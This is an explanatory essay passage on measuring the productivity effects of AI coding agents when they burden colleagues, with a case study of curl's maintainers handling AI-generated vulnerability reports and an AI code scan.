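Giving every developer an agent raises output by a third, from 10 pull requests each to 13.3, but a trial that gives agents to only half the team makes them appear to double output. In the trial, each developer spends 40 hours on reviews and has 80 left for writing, which is enough for 16 pull requests with an agent or eight without. The comparison exaggerates the gain because the agents also slow down the developers who don't have them, from 10 pull requests to eight. A manager who looked only at the trial might hold that lower output against them.

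The estimates of He and colleagues could have the same problem, because they compared AI users with other developers at the same company. If the large increase in pull requests took time away from colleagues who did not use AI, subtracting the change in those colleagues' results would make AI look better than it was. The bias could also go the other way, because the company expanded automated review in response to AI-written code, which may have helped everyone. Demirer and colleagues used a comparison group from a year earlier, when fewer people had agents, so other people's AI-written code should have harmed that group's results less. But anything else that changed during that year might be mistaken for an effect of AI.

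There is some direct evidence that AI coding assistants shift work between developers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Less experienced contributors produced more, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less new code of their own. A trial that measured only the contributors with the largest gains would have missed the effect on core developers.

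A company can avoid much of the problem by randomising whole teams, so that every developer on some teams has an agent and nobody on the others does. The comparison in the example is then between 13.3 and 10, which gives the right answer because the reviewers' lost time lowers the output of the same team that gains from the agents.

Randomising by team works only if teams review their own code. A security group that checks code from the whole company would also slow down the teams without agents. Randomising by team also misses problems that appear after the trial, such as the duplicate rounding function, unless the company keeps the groups separate for years. And it cannot measure an outcome that nobody records. For example, if reviewers respond to a heavier load by reading less carefully, the number of pull requests may not change.

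Team trials need more developers too, because teammates tend to resemble one another. With teams of *m* people, the number of independent developers that a sample of *n* is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ runs from 0, if teammates are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they are identical. With 200 developers in teams of ten and ρ = 0.2, the trial is about as informative as one with 71 independent developers.

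A company can measure how much agents reduce colleagues' output by varying the share of people who have them. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) describes a two-stage design for this, with vaccines as the main application. The company first randomly assigns each team to have agents for none, half or all of its members. It then randomly picks which members of the mixed teams get them. If developers without agents each produce ten pull requests a month on teams with no agents and eight on mixed teams, their colleagues' agents reduce their output by two pull requests a month.

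### The reports that curl receives

No trial inside a company will measure the burdens on people outside it. Open-source maintainers are particularly exposed because anyone can send them work. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations. In 2019, the project began paying people who found security vulnerabilities, and this bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg explains why he closed the program at the end of January 2026. More than 15% of reports had once identified real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, largely because people were submitting convincing nonsense written by AI tools.

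Stenberg had estimated that each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. At 5%, it spends 30 to 240. The upper figures are probably too high, since the team can dismiss some bad reports within minutes. Still, the time needed to find a real vulnerability roughly tripled, and the people who sent the reports did almost none of that work.

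According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg also added a form that asked people to declare whether their reports involved AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning users did not help much either, because they could open another account the next day.

Nonsense reports largely stopped after curl ended its bounty, but the evidence points to better AI tools as the main cause. The tools were improving quickly at the time, and in March 2026 curl also returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left when the bounty ended. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities is back to 15–16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. Judging by their wording and detail, he thinks nearly all of them involve AI. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects told him that they saw the same trend, which the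 end of curl's bounty can hardly explain.

Better vulnerability reports have created more work for curl's small team. Each report now takes hours to days to handle, and good ones take longer than bad ones because the team cannot dismiss them (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his working time on them. In one week in October, the team received about ten a day, according to his weekly log (2026). Even at 1.5 hours each, ten reports take 15 hours of work a day, and most of the team's members have other jobs. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that the team can't simply ignore reports written with AI's help, because many describe real flaws that would leave users exposed.

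The project has responded by shifting some of the burden onto others. Since 26 October it has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones.

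The benefits also go mostly to strangers. curl's release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security software, says its system found 18 of them. One flaw it found had been in the program for 25 years. AISLE has an interest in promoting this story, but its announcement quotes Stenberg saying that the collaboration has helped curl fix vulnerabilities faster than ever before. Neither AISLE nor the would-be victim will ever know if those fixes prevented a break-in.

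At the curl project's request, Anthropic's scanning service examined curl's code in November and reported 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers found that five were vulnerabilities, all minor, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner would score 11% on a test that counted only vulnerabilities and 91% on one that counted any real problem. Neither score accounts for the maintainers' time or the value of the fixes to users.

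Stenberg thinks the findings of AI tools are often worth little, because they tend to be problems that no user has ever run into. He also thinks other people with similar tools would probably have reported the same flaws if Anthropic had not. By the but-for test, Anthropic's scan may therefore have contributed less than its 41 real findings suggest, and it may also have added less work than it appears to have. Two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.
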